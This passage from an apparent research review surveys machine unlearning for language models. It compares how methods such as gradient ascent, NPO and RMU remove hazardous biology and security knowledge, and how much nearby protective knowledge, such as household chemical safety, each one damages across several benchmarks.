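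| Version | Facts only in the forget document (lower is better) | Shared facts | Facts only in retained documents | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all five | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Trained on four | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent + GD | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 38.6 |
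| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| NPO + GD | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
| NPO + KL | 30.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 37.7 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vectors | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

No method came close to the model trained on four documents. RMU kept the most shared knowledge but removed the least of the target knowledge. Gradient ascent removed the most but lost about half of the shared facts. TAU did worse than gradient ascent on both measures, losing about two-thirds of the shared facts and removing less of the target.

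Relative to the model trained on four documents, every method except RMU did more damage to shared facts than to facts found only in the retained documents, even though four of the five documents still supported the shared facts. This is probably because gradient ascent makes the whole forget document less probable, and five-sixths of that document is about shared professors. Training on the retain set at the same time did not prevent the loss, although that set contained the same facts.

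The comparison between methods is less reliable. Jeung and colleagues stopped each run after the first pass through the data that brought the score on retained-only facts below 70. NPO stopped at 69.6 and gradient ascent at 52.5, so some of the apparent difference between methods probably comes from how far each run fell below 70.

Retain deviation rose for most methods, including NPO, which had not yet fully erased the target. Jeung and colleagues conclude in the published version that current methods either erase information that should be retained or fail to erase the target fully.

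DUSK tests only facts that share a document. A model can keep the facts about each shared professor without those about the other 12, so DUSK has no case like the bleach warning. Its rule for what to keep also comes from copyright and privacy, where a fact may stay if another permitted source contains it. Applied to hazards, that rule would keep the bleach warning, which is printed on many bottles, but it would also keep any dangerous fact that appears in two textbooks.

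### The overlap in real documents

Real forget texts also overlap with retain texts. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined MUSE, a benchmark in which models must forget news articles and books. They used a program to reduce the texts to simple facts and looked for exact matches. They found that 31.7% of the facts in the news forget set and 33.7% of those in the books forget set also appeared in the corresponding retain set.

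These figures are rough. Jiang and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the program had extracted only 76% of the news facts and 61% of the book facts accurately. Exact matching also misses any fact that is worded differently.

When a fact appears in both the forget set and the retain set, a model that correctly keeps it can look as if it failed to forget. Jiang and colleagues asked a model unlearned with task vectors about every fact in the news forget set and counted 18,166 cases in which it still gave the answer. When they left out the facts that also appeared in the retain set, 4,853 cases remained. So 73% of the apparent failures involved facts the model was supposed to keep. A developer who tuned a method to lower the first count would be rewarded for removing those facts too.

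### Generated forget sets

If whole papers bring in too much, a developer could write the forget set from scratch. The method in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needs only the name of a subject, such as "biosecurity". GPT-4o-mini listed ten branches of the subject, then 20 topics for each branch at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD. It wrote five textbook chapters on each of the 800 topics. The researchers split the chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest.

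This saves a lot of work, but it doesn't clearly reduce the amount of protective knowledge marked for removal. A chapter for ten-year-olds on biosecurity, the practice of guarding against dangerous organisms, will presumably be about washing hands and staying home when ill, and the method has no step that excludes such chapters from the material to be removed.

Results for medicine vary by model. Zhu and colleagues tried representation rerouting, which changes a model's internal activations as RMU does, with both the generated biology texts and the WMDP papers. On Mistral-7B, the college medicine score fell from 57.8% to 46.8% with the generated texts but only to 56.8% with the papers. On Llama-3-8B, it fell from 63.0% to only 59.9% with the generated texts but to 43.0% with the papers. Llama also kept more hazardous biology knowledge with the generated texts, scoring 37.7% against 29.2%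 with the papers, so the smaller drop in medicine came partly from weaker unlearning.

Unlearning with either computer security forget set also damaged Llama's introductory knowledge of the field. Its score on MMLU's computer security subject fell from 77.0% to 35.0% with the generated texts and to 22.7%, slightly below chance, with the WMDP texts. Its overall MMLU score fell by only half a point in both cases.

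Carelessly chosen text can do even more damage. Another forget set came from CTFTime, a site about hacking competitions, and was filtered more simply, by length or keyword. When Zhu and colleagues used it with RMU on Mistral, the model's score on school arithmetic dropped from 50.2% to 4.5%.

### Removing only the informative words

A narrower approach is to leave the documents alone and push hardest on the words that carry the knowledge. In the sentence "she wrote in the genre of romance", only "romance" tells you anything about her. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, find such words by entropy, which is high when the original text could have continued in many ways and low when the next word is nearly certain. For a passage of *n* tokens, where *H<sub>i</sub>* is the entropy at token *i*, each token gets the weight

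$$\omega_i=\frac{n\,H_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}H_j}$$

and the forgetting loss at that token is multiplied by this weight. If four words have entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, their weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 3.2. The total push stays the same, but 80% of it now falls on the last word.

Koh and colleagues checked the weights against labels marking the informative words in the TOFU answers. They measured how often a method gives an informative word more weight than a filler word. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best method based only on the probability of the correct word scored 0.66, and entropy beat every alternative by at least 0.06. A rule that picked out nouns did fairly well, but it gives nouns that only repeat the question the same weight as the others.

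Weighting the unlearning of each word by entropy, the model's uncertainty about that word, should spare grammar and common phrases. It does less to protect a warning like "never mix bleach with ammonia", because the informative words are the ones that name the hazard. Entropy also doesn't measure danger. A model trained on the bleach warning thousands of times may predict its ending with near certainty, so those words would get little weight and the warning would stay mostly intact. Advice about a rarer poison would probably get more weight and suffer more damage.

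### A protect set for household chemicals

Someone has to list each fact that should be kept, because none of these techniques determines which ones those are. For a few household products, the list might look like this.

| Fact | Protective use | Hazardous fact it depends on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mix bleach with ammonia or other cleaners | Prevention | The mixture can give off a poisonous gas | Keep |
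| Coughing and stinging eyes while cleaning can be signs of poisonous fumes | Recognition | Some fumes from cleaning products harm the lungs | Keep |
| After mixing cleaners, get into fresh air and ring a poison centre | Treatment | The mixture can give off a poisonous gas | Keep |
| Don't make someone vomit after swallowing drain cleaner | Treatment | Drain cleaner burns the throat, and would burn it again on the way up | Keep |
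| Homes with fuel-burning heaters need a carbon monoxide alarm | Detection | The gas is poisonous and has no smell | Keep |
| The danger from swallowed hydrogen peroxide depends on its strength and the amount | Treatment | Large or concentrated doses cause serious injury | Keep in a less specific form: ring a poison centre with the bottle to hand |
| Store pool chemicals in their own containers, away from other products | Prevention | Some of them react violently with other products | Keep in a less specific form: the rule and the reason, without a list of reactions |
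| What makes a mixture of cleaners give off more gas | None in a home | The same fact | Remove |

The verdicts keep only as much detail as someone needs to do the right thing. For the first five facts, that includes what the hazard is. Removing this from the model would protect almost nobody, since it's printed on the bottle or in the heater's instructions. A model could be more dangerous than a label if it added what the label leaves out, but that information is in the last row and can be removed without removing the other facts.

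The verdict on hydrogen peroxide is the most debatable because parents and poison centre staff may use the same model. A less specific version would still tell a parent whom to ring, but it would leave out the doses that the staff need.

If each row of the table were simply rewritten as a question, a model that had forgotten all its chemistry could still do well by always choosing the most cautious answer. So the test also needs questions where the most cautious answer is wrong, such as whether it's safe to dilute bleach with cold water as the label directs. Wording each of the seven facts to keep in 25 ways would make 175 questions, but a model that loses one fact will probably fail most of the questions about it, so the margin of error is wider than it would be for 175 unrelated questions.

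### Existing tests of protective knowledge

Researchers can use existing benchmarks for some protect sets. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests whether language models understand safety in scientific laboratories. One question shows a picture of liquid nitrogen and asks which of four dangers does not apply to it. The answer is fire, because nitrogen doesn't burn. Frostbite, a burst container and suffocation are all real dangers. To choose correctly, a model has to know how liquid nitrogen can hurt someone, so here too the protective knowledge includes the hazard. General caution doesn't help, because all four options sound dangerous.

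None of the unlearning experiments described so far uses *LabSafety Bench* or any test written specifically for defensive computer security. Li and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all rely on MMLU to measure the knowledge that remains in those fields, and its computer security questions are the closest these experiments come to a defensive test.

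## Searching for lost knowledge with generated questions

MMLU dates from 2020, before anyone tried to unlearn hazardous knowledge, so it reveals a loss only where one of its questions happens to fall. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, instead generated new questions and looked for ones that an unlearned model could no longer answer. They call such a question a knowledge hole if it meets four conditions:

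1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. Nothing in the forget set would help to answer it.

Suppose a developer removes documents about the poisonous gases that cleaning products can give off. The question "Why does bleach take the colour out of a shirt?" is a knowledge hole if the model used to explain this and now writes nonsense. "What should I do if I've mixed bleach and ammonia?" is not a knowledge hole if any removed document contained the first-aid advice, because the fourth condition counts that loss as intended. The definition therefore covers damage outside the forget set but not the loss of protective knowledge inside it.

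### Two ways to find the questions

For the keyword questions, a language model reads each text in the forget set, picks out four or five terms and writes a harmless general question about each. In one worked example that Ko and colleagues gave the model, a text about poisoning leads to a question about how people can protect themselves from spiked drinks. This step doesn't involve the unlearned model.

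The searched questions come from a second language model, Llama-2-7B, trained by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely the more reward they earn. Each round goes like this:

1. The question writer receives a starting question, either a keyword question or one based on the retain set, and writes a new one.
2. The unlearned model answers it.
3. A third model, GPT-4o mini, acts as judge and turns the question and answer into a reward from 0 to 10.
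4. Training adjusts the question writer so that it produces more questions like those that earned high rewards.

A question that makes no sense gets no reward, whatever the answer. A sensible question gets a reward of 10 if the answer is gibberish or unrelated. For any other sensible question, the reward is higher when the answer is worse. The question writer also gets a bonus for questions that differ in wording and meaning from earlier ones, because otherwise it could find one weakness and keep asking about it.

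Ko and colleagues kept only the questions that scored the full 10. A fluent, plausible but wrong answer scores lower, so the search discards the question that produced it. This is a serious gap for protective knowledge, where such answers are probably the most harmful kind of failure.

GPT-4o mini then removed badly formed questions from both sets, along with any that a text in the forget set could help answer. Ko and colleagues also removed near-duplicates from the searched questions and cut the set until it was about as varied as the keyword questions.

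| Method | Keyword questions written | Kept | Searched questions found | Left after filtering | Left after removing repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1,000 | 105 | 1,627 | 359 | 75 |
| LLMU | 200 | 161 | 1,837 | 1,640 | 350 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 200 | 161 | 1,938 | 1,678 | 350 |
| NPO + GD | 200 | 161 | 1,334 | 1,119 | 300 |

### Broken answers behind a steady exam score

For RMU, Ko and colleagues used the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released. They applied the other three methods to Mistral-7B, with a forget set of 50 harmful exchanges about subjects such as drugs and weapons, and stopped unlearning once the model gave no harmful answers to the 50 prompts. A judge model then scored answers from 1 to 10. The percentages are the share of answers that scored 1 after unlearning.

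| Method | Keyword questions | Searched questions | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.848 → 4.495 (45.7%) | 7.747 → 1.040 (98.7%) | 0.585 → 0.574 | 7.260 → 6.960 |
| LLMU | 7.261 → 3.453 (38.5%) | 5.883 → 1.129 (89.4%) | 0.535 → 0.512 | 6.700 → 5.076 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 7.261 → 2.255 (75.2%) | 6.103 → 1.126 (89.4%) | 0.535 → 0.516 | 6.700 → 5.494 |
| NPO + GD | 7.261 → 3.658 (31.7%) | 6.217 → 1.187 (82.3%) | 0.535 → 0.536 | 6.700 → 6.038 |

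RMU barely changed the model's MMLU score but lowered its score on the keyword questions by more than three points out of ten. MMLU's multiple-choice format can't explain much of this difference, because the score on MT-Bench, a general test that requires written answers, fell by only 0.3 points. The damage is mostly in subjects that neither MMLU nor MT-Bench covers well.

The evidence that ordinary tests miss the damage is weaker for the other methods. LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant answers, lowered the MT-Bench score by nearly a quarter, a drop large enough that anyone who ran the test should have suspected damage.

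The search found different kinds of questions for different unlearning methods. The questions it found against RMU were almost all about viruses, vaccines and diagnosis, although many of the starting questions came from unrelated Wikipedia articles. Those it found against the other methods covered cooking, folklore, law and entertainment. Ataee and Triantafillou likewise found, across 12 methods, that similar amounts of forgetting can come with quite different patterns of collateral loss. Questions found by attacking one unlearned model are therefore probably a poor test of another.

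Several of the printed failures concern protective knowledge. After RMU, the model wrote fragments when asked why laboratories use a standard protocol to inactivate viruses. After LLMU, it answered a question about disposing of dangerous chemicals with a remark about the history of the word "India". After gradient ascent with KL, it repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible.

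When asked how to wash one's hands, the same model started well, recommending soap and then hand sanitiser with at least 60% alcohol, but this answer also broke down into "here". The model seems more likely to have lost the ability to finish an answer than to have lost the facts. "Knowledge hole" is slightly misleading for such cases, and also for one of LLMU's searched questions, which asked what makes the model feel most alive.

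### What a 98.7% failure rate means

The most quoted figure from this work is that 98.7% of the searched questions failed under RMU, with 74 of 75 getting the lowest score. Ko and colleagues had kept each question because the unlearned model answered it with gibberish or something unrelated, so a failure rate near 100% was almost guaranteed.

If a model fails one harmless question in a thousand, a search through 100,000 questions would find about 100 failures, and the model would fail nearly all of a test made only of those questions. A model that fails half of all harmless questions would get the same result on a test built this way. So we can infer almost nothing from the 98.7% about how often an ordinary user would get a useless answer.

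The search found at least 74 counterexamples to the claim that RMU leaves harmless biology intact. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B averaged 7.747 on these questions, and none of its answers got a 1.

Even the comparison with the original model is a little unfair. Every language model answers some questions badly, and another model will usually do better on questions chosen because the first one failed them. A fairer test would run the same search against the original Zephyr-7B and compare how many failures each search finds, but Ko and colleagues report no such search.

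A model can score very low on questions found by the search even if it has lost little knowledge near the forget set. After 400 steps of LLMU, a partly unlearned model still gave harmful answers to 27 of the 50 prompts, and its keyword score had barely fallen, from 7.261 to 7.155. But the search found questions on which it averaged 1.712.

At step 600 of the same run, the model gave harmful answers to only two of the 50 prompts and still scored 7.012 on the keyword questions. By step 740 it gave none, but its keyword score had dropped to 3.447. Almost all the measured damage to keyword performance therefore came while training eliminated the last two harmful answers. A developer would want to know whether other runs show the same pattern, because if they do, the choice of when to stop matters a great deal.

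### Better estimates of how much is lost

The keyword questions give a fairer estimate of how often a model fails because nobody chose them for making a model fail. Under RMU, 45.7% of the answers to the 105 questions got the lowest score, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. This estimate applies to questions that ask for general information about terms in the forget texts, not to everything people ask a chatbot.

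Results also vary a lot from run to run. Ko and colleagues ran LLMU three times, training all the model's parameters instead of the small set of added weights used in the main experiment. The keyword score fell from 7.33 to an average of 5.24, with a standard deviation of 2.05. Two other judge models gave similar averages, so the uncertainty comes mainly from the unlearning rather than the judge.

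Random samples of ordinary knowledge show average losses much milder than a failure rate of 98.7%. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) used gradient ascent to remove sets of Wikipedia passages from Llama-3.1-8B, then tested the model with multiple-choice questions written from Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the removed passages, 3.6 points on other passages about the same subject and 2.9 points on distant subjects. The subjects were not hazardous, and multiple-choice questions may understate the damage to written answers.

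### The 895 questions that the filter removed

Filtering left 161 of the 200 keyword questions for the three methods that removed 50 harmful exchanges, but only 105 of 1,000 for RMU, whose forget set consists of biology papers.

The instructions for these questions had asked for general biology that carried no potential risk. Ko and colleagues think so many questions were ruled out because the papers contain a lot of harmless text that could answer them. For example, they note that if the forget set defines COVID-19, a question about COVID-19 can't count as a knowledge hole, even in a harmless context.

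If that explanation is right, the forget papers contain a lot of ordinary biology that nobody had a reason to remove. The 895 discarded questions are only a rough measure of it, because the filter also removed badly formed questions. Papers are also much longer than the harmful exchanges, so they are more likely to contain the answer to a question about one of their own terms.

The filter kept only the tenth of the questions that the forget papers could not help to answer, so the score of 4.495 does not cover the rest. The model probably did worse on the removed questions, because RMU trained directly on text about them. To measure how much protective knowledge a user has lost, a researcher would have to put the harmless questions back and report their scores separately. Some of these questions would make good candidates for a protect set, once an expert had checked that the answers are harmless.

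### Harmless requests in the style of harmful answers

Ko and colleagues tested only models that read text. You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, extended the idea to models that also read images and looked for a different kind of damage. They suspected that unlearning harmful instructions would also damage a model's ability to handle the ordinary phrasing of instructions.

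The researchers used GPT-4o to remove the content from harmful answers in the forget set, leaving patterns such as a numbered list of steps or a phrase like "fill A with B". GPT-4o then wrote requests that used those patterns for harmless subjects such as cooking, gardening and daily routines. In one request, someone who can't open a jar describes two methods they have already considered and asks for others. The researchers checked all 800 requests by hand and paired them with harmless images.

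On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open-weight model, RMU reduced the average quality of the answers from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10. The model's score on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, rose slightly, from 23.80 to 25.32. But its score fell from 39.56 to 31.69 on VizWiz, another general test, which uses photographs and questions from blind people.

Training the model to answer harmful requests with "I don't know" raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 1.25% to 32.5% and lowered the average quality to 3.96.

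You and colleagues conclude that all the methods they compared forget well and keep general ability but fail on the new requests. Their figures for LLaVA support this only for RMU and the refusal method. A version of gradient ascent barely reduced harmful answers, from 65.0% of attempts to 60.3%, and after NPO the model scored zero on all three general tests.

Nobody selected these 800 requests for making a model fail, so the 1.47 is a real average. But each request imitates the phrasing of a harmful answer, which makes the set a harder test than a random sample of harmless requests. The loss could matter for protective knowledge because first-aid advice usually comes as numbered steps. The experiment didn't test for lost visual knowledge, for example by checking whether a model that has unlearned pictures of weapons still recognises a garden tool.

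You et al. also propose a repair, SPAR, which is designed to keep common phrasing out of the forgetting loss and trains the model to predict the connecting words around blanked-out content. On LLaVA, it restored the quality of harmless answers to 7.07 without bringing back any harmful ones. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller model, harmful requests succeeded 80.33% of the time after SPAR, compared with 17.00% before any unlearning. Harmless answers from that model scored 7.16, so checking only those would have made the repair look successful.

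### Putting the lost items back

Ko and colleagues took the model that LLMU had damaged and tried to teach it the lost answers again, training it only on the keyword and searched questions they had found.

Ordinary training on the answers raised the keyword score from 3.453 to 7.491, slightly above the original model's. It also raised the harm score, the share of the 50 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, from 0 to 0.10. Training the model to match the original model's predictions on the same questions instead raised the keyword score to 7.233 and the harm score to 0.90. This restored harmful answers to 45 of the 50 prompts, even though the training questions were all harmless.

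That result suggests that LLMU suppressed the harmful knowledge but left most of it in place, as RMU did with Qwen3.5's hazardous biology knowledge.

The recovered scores are also weaker evidence of recovery than they seem, because Ko and colleagues had used their protect set as a retain set. A new search after the repair found more failures, with average scores of 1.460 when the repair used ordinary training and 2.250 when it trained the model to match the original. This search again selected questions the model failed, so neither set shows how much similar knowledge the repair restored.

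The second attempt started again from the original model and put the lost items in the retain set before unlearning. The first run used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as the retain set. For the next run, Ko and colleagues kept 117 of those questions and added 100 keyword questions and 600 found by searching. They then unlearned, searched for new failures, swapped some of those into the retain set, and repeated. Every run stopped when the harm score reached zero.

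| Run | Keyword score | Score on newly searched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original retain set | 3.453 | 1.129 |
| Round 1 | 6.149 | 1.137 |
| Round 2 | 2.447 | 1.060 |
| Round 3 | 4.658 | 1.086 |

Round 1 looks promising because the benefit apparently spread to questions the model had not trained on. The 100 keyword questions in the retain set averaged 6.091 and all 161 averaged 6.149, so the 61 left out of the retain set must have averaged about 6.2, up from about 3.5. The 600 searched questions improved much less, from 1.109 to 2.247, even though the model was training on them.

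The gain disappeared in round 2 and partly returned in round 3. Ko and colleagues compare this to an onion, where fixing one layer of losses exposes another. They may be right, but the scores on newly searched questions can't establish it, because a search designed to find failures will nearly always find some. The swings in the keyword score could also be chance, given how much three runs of the same method differed. The retain set stayed at 817 items throughout, so each round's additions displaced other items.

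### Choosing the retain set before unlearning

Ko and colleagues conclude that developers should predict which harmless knowledge is at risk and protect it from the start. Su and colleagues have built such a predictor. It estimates how much unlearning the forget texts will damage knowledge of the texts a developer wants to keep, by comparing the two sets on features such as length, vocabulary and meaning. On subjects left out of its training, the best version explained between 53% and 87% of the variation in damage, depending on the model and the unlearning method. The most informative feature was the distance in meaning between the two sets. Su and colleagues did not test RMU, and the predictor estimates changes in perplexity, which don't always lead to wrong answers.

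*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also finds that the retain items closest to the forget set are harmed most, so it samples them more often during unlearning. Using nearby text doesn't always help much. In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), replacing Wikipedia text with text about neighbouring subjects raised the average score on neighbouring knowledge only from 0.564 to 0.584 for gradient ascent with a retaining loss. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) finds that including several kinds of neighbour works better than relying on any single kind.

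Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, got larger gains from a broad retain set planned in advance. One of their experiments removed facts about the 1986 Challenger shuttle disaster from a small Llama model. The retain set included facts about the shuttle itself, other disasters, unrelated questions phrased like the forget questions, and unrelated questions containing the word "Challenger". They then tested the model on different harmless questions. The original model answered 51.1% of these correctly. After gradient ascent with a retaining loss, the model scored 23.8% when trained with an older, narrower retain set and 45.2% with the new one. The model trained with the new set also forgot more of the target facts.

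Some methods benefited more than others. NPO's score on harmless questions fell from 40.8% to 39.8%, although it forgot far more. The new training data also included better forget questions, so the retain set may not account for all of the improvement.

Some of the losses under the narrower set affected the models' handling of individual words. When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger", all but one of the unlearned models gave a wrong answer or gibberish, because they had seen the word only in material marked for removal. A developer who removes knowledge about cleaning products could cause the same problem with the word "bleach", so the retain set should include some sentences about laundry.

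## Harmless questions close to the removed subject

The knowledge most at risk lies just outside the removed subject, where MMLU has few questions and questions found by search can't show how common failures are. Researchers have since tried two other tests. In one, they ask harmless expert questions about subjects next to the hazard, such as how doctors diagnose a viral infection. In the other, they ask an ordinary question on any subject, such as algebra, in a prompt that also mentions the removed subject. If a model can answer the algebra question alone but not in that prompt, it still has the knowledge but can't use it when the removed subject is mentioned.

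### How GPT-5.2 wrote the nearby questions

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, extended WMDP into WMDP++, which adds 100 harmless questions on biology and 100 on computer security. GPT-5.2 wrote them in stages:

1. It read the hazardous WMDP questions and suggested 25 categories for each field.
2. It wrote four questions for each category, at PhD level and in the style of the WMDP questions. The instructions ruled out anything that would help someone do harm.
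3. Three language models, including GPT-5.2 itself, judged whether each question was correct, needed expert knowledge and was harmless.

A human expert also checked the computer security questions and found them relevant, correct and safe. No biologist checked the biology questions, because that would have taken too much of a specialist's time. Diamant and colleagues argue that the computer security result shows that the procedure works. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model that writes sound questions about software can still be wrong about viruses, and one of the three judges was judging questions it had written.

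The biology instructions suggested the principles of diagnosis as one subject, and the computer security ones suggested how to detect attacks. Both are protective knowledge, so some of these questions would suit a protect set. The published scores don't separate those questions from the rest.

### Nearby and hazardous knowledge fall together

Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's score on the nearby biology questions fell from 98% to 47%, a retention of (47 − 25) / (98 − 25), or 30%. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.7% to 57.6%, a retention of 97%. Retention on MMLU's school and college biology questions was 94%, so testing on those alone would have shown little of the loss.

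Diamant and colleagues tested five methods on two models. Four appear in earlier sections. The fifth, OrthoGrad, removes the part of each forgetting step that would also affect the retain texts. The table gives scores, with retention in brackets.

| Model and method | Hazardous biology | Nearby biology | Hazardous security | Nearby security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zephyr-7B, original** | 65.9% | 98% | 41.8% | 96% |
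| RMU | 31.7% (16%) | 47% (30%) | 30.4% (32%) | 46% (30%) |
| ELM | 26.6% (4%) | 28% (4%) | 29.3% (26%) | 35% (14%) |
| NPO | 25.3% (1%) | 26% (1%) | 32.5% (45%) | 56% (44%) |
| SimNPO | 45.6% (50%) | 67% (58%) | 34.0% (54%) | 62% (52%) |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7% (14%) | 36% (15%) | 25.0% (0%) | 30% (7%) |
| **Llama-3-8B, original** | 69.1% | 100% | 44.4% | 97% |
| RMU | 25.0% (0%) | 26% (1%) | 26.6% (8%) | 25% (0%) |
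| ELM | 33.2% (19%) | 48% (31%) | 30.2% (26%) | 38% (18%) |
| NPO | 29.5% (10%) | 36% (15%) | 36.2% (58%) | 77% (72%) |
| SimNPO | 26.1% (2%) | 29% (5%) | 27.6% (13%) | 35% (14%) |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% (5%) | 38% (17%) | 27.6% (14%) | 57% (44%) |

SimNPO kept the most nearby biology knowledge on Zephyr-7B, at 67%, but this lead probably comes mostly from weaker unlearning, since it also left half of the hazardous biology in place. It lowered the MMLU score to 47.4%, a much larger loss of general knowledge than RMU caused.

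The same pattern holds in 19 of the table's 20 combinations of model, method and field, where retention of nearby knowledge is within 15 points of retention of hazardous knowledge. The exception is OrthoGrad on Llama-3 in computer security, where the model kept 44% of the nearby knowledge and 14% of the hazardous knowledge. That result is uncertain because the original model scored only 44.4% on the hazardous questions, so a two-point change in the score moves retention by ten points.

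The results also depend on how each method was tuned. For most methods on Zephyr-7B, Diamant and colleagues used models that each method's inventors had released. For Llama-3, they tuned four of the five methods themselves, looking for the largest fall in hazardous knowledge with the smallest fall in MMLU score. RMU did far more general damage on Llama-3 than on Zephyr-7B, lowering the MMLU score from 60.1% to 40.2% in the biology run. A developer who tuned with a separate set of harmless questions close to the removed subject might get a better result than any in the table.

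### What 100 questions can show

The sampling error of a score depends on the share of correct answers *p* and the number of questions *n*:

$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.47\times0.53}{100}}\approx 0.05$$

The usual 95% margin is about twice this standard error, so RMU's score of 47% could be anywhere from 37% to 57%, and its retention of 30% anywhere from 17% to 44%. Even so, RMU's fall of 51 points is about ten standard errors, which is too large to be luck. SimNPO's 20-point lead over RMU is also larger than the margin for a difference between two such scores, which is about 13 points. A model that guesses every answer will usually score between 17% and 33%, so the test can't distinguish ELM's 28% or NPO's 26% from guessing, or from each other.

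Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. A protect set needs nearly 400 questions to be accurate to within five points either way.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, which four questions from the same category probably are not. With *m* questions per category and a correlation ρ between their results, a test of *n* questions is worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

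If ρ were 0.3, 100 questions in groups of four would give about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the margin of error around 47% would grow from 10 points to between 13 and 14.

Four questions are far too few to judge a category. A model that guesses gets at least one of the four right 68% of the time and two or more right about a quarter of the time. So WMDP++ can show that a model has lost a lot of nearby knowledge, but not whether that knowledge was about the principles of diagnosis or the evolution of viruses.

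### PhD-level questions that a small model gets right

Zephyr-7B, a small model, scored 98% on supposedly PhD-level biology questions but only 72% on MMLU's school and college biology questions. Llama-3-8B got every nearby biology question right. Either the questions cover facts that nearly every model knows, or their wording gives the answer away. For example, when a language model writes a question, the correct option may be longer or more carefully qualified than the others.

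One can check for this by showing a model the four options without the question. If it scores well above 25%, the options contain clues. Diamant and colleagues report no such check. If the options alone were enough to score 60%, a model that had lost all its biology knowledge could still score 60%, and by the retention formula it would appear to have kept nearly half of that knowledge.

The unlearned models that scored around 26% evidently couldn't use any such clues. If the clues exist, unlearning must have disrupted how these models process the whole question, beyond removing some of their biology knowledge.

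When the original model answers nearly every test question correctly, a later failure is almost certainly due to unlearning, and dividing by the high starting score keeps the retention ratio stable. But such a test can't measure what happens to facts the model recalled less reliably before unlearning, which may be more fragile.

### An ordinary question next to a forbidden one

People often ask several questions in one message. Someone might ask which gas bleach and ammonia give off and also how to get red wine out of a tablecloth. A model that has unlearned poisonous gases should be unable to answer the first question but still answer the second.

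Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, tested this by putting one forget question and one retain question in the same prompt, in both orders. Let *R* be the average score on the retain question over the two orders and *F* the average score on the forget question. Then

$$\text{SEPS}=\max(R-F,\;0)$$

A perfect model scores 1 because it answers every retain question and no forget question. A model that answers everything scores 0, and so does a model that answers nothing. For protective knowledge, *R* matters more than the difference.

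Most of their experiments used TOFU's invented authors. One method trained the model to treat every next word as equally likely on the forget texts. When asked one question at a time, the model scored 0.72 for keeping knowledge and 0.97 for forgetting, but its SEPS score was 0.04. When a prompt also contained a forget question, the model answered the retain question about as badly as a forget question.

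Models trained to reply "I don't know" failed differently, and the best of them scored 0.28. They had been trained only on one question at a time, and some did badly even when both questions were harmless, answering the second less well than a forget question asked alone. These prompts had nothing to do with the removed knowledge, so this failure came from the training format. When Jeung and colleagues trained a model on prompts with two questions, its score rose to 0.55.

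They also tested Li and colleagues' released RMU model on WMDP. GPT-4 wrote 100 harmless middle-school-level questions in each of biology, chemistry and computer security. RMU did well on single questions in all three fields but separated the mixed ones poorly, especially in biology, where it had done best on single questions.

The computer security questions were about passwords, privacy and behaviour online, so they come close to a protect set for ordinary users. The chemistry questions don't, because GPT-4 was instructed to leave out dangerous combinations of chemicals, which excludes safety knowledge such as the warning on a bleach bottle not to mix it with other cleaners.

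### How much of the failure is due to unlearning?

In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a larger collection of mixed prompts. They turned WMDP's biology and chemistry questions into open-ended ones and joined each to a question from a college subject such as astronomy or sociology. They measured how much of the original model's answer to the college question reappeared in the unlearned model's answer, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

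After gradient ascent, Zephyr-7B scored 0.23 when given the college question alone and 0.06 when given both questions. With NPO the score fell from 0.19 to 0.06, and with SCRUB from 0.33 to 0.10. Hu and colleagues conclude that popular unlearning methods retain knowledge poorly when a prompt mixes the two kinds of question.

Their results don't include the original model's own score on the mixed prompts as a control. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports this score, which is only 0.24. So the original model, with all its knowledge intact, also repeats little of its earlier answer when it has to deal with two questions. It may phrase things differently or run out of room.

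Mixing the questions did little extra harm, as measured by word overlap. Most of the apparent effect disappears when each mixed score is divided by 0.24, the original model's score on mixed prompts. Gradient ascent kept 24% of the original model's score on mixed prompts and 23% on single ones. NPO kept 24% and 19%, and RMU, which Ling and colleagues added, kept 54% and 56%. Word overlap is a crude measure, though, and in one printed example an unlearned model began repeating symbols before it reached the second question.

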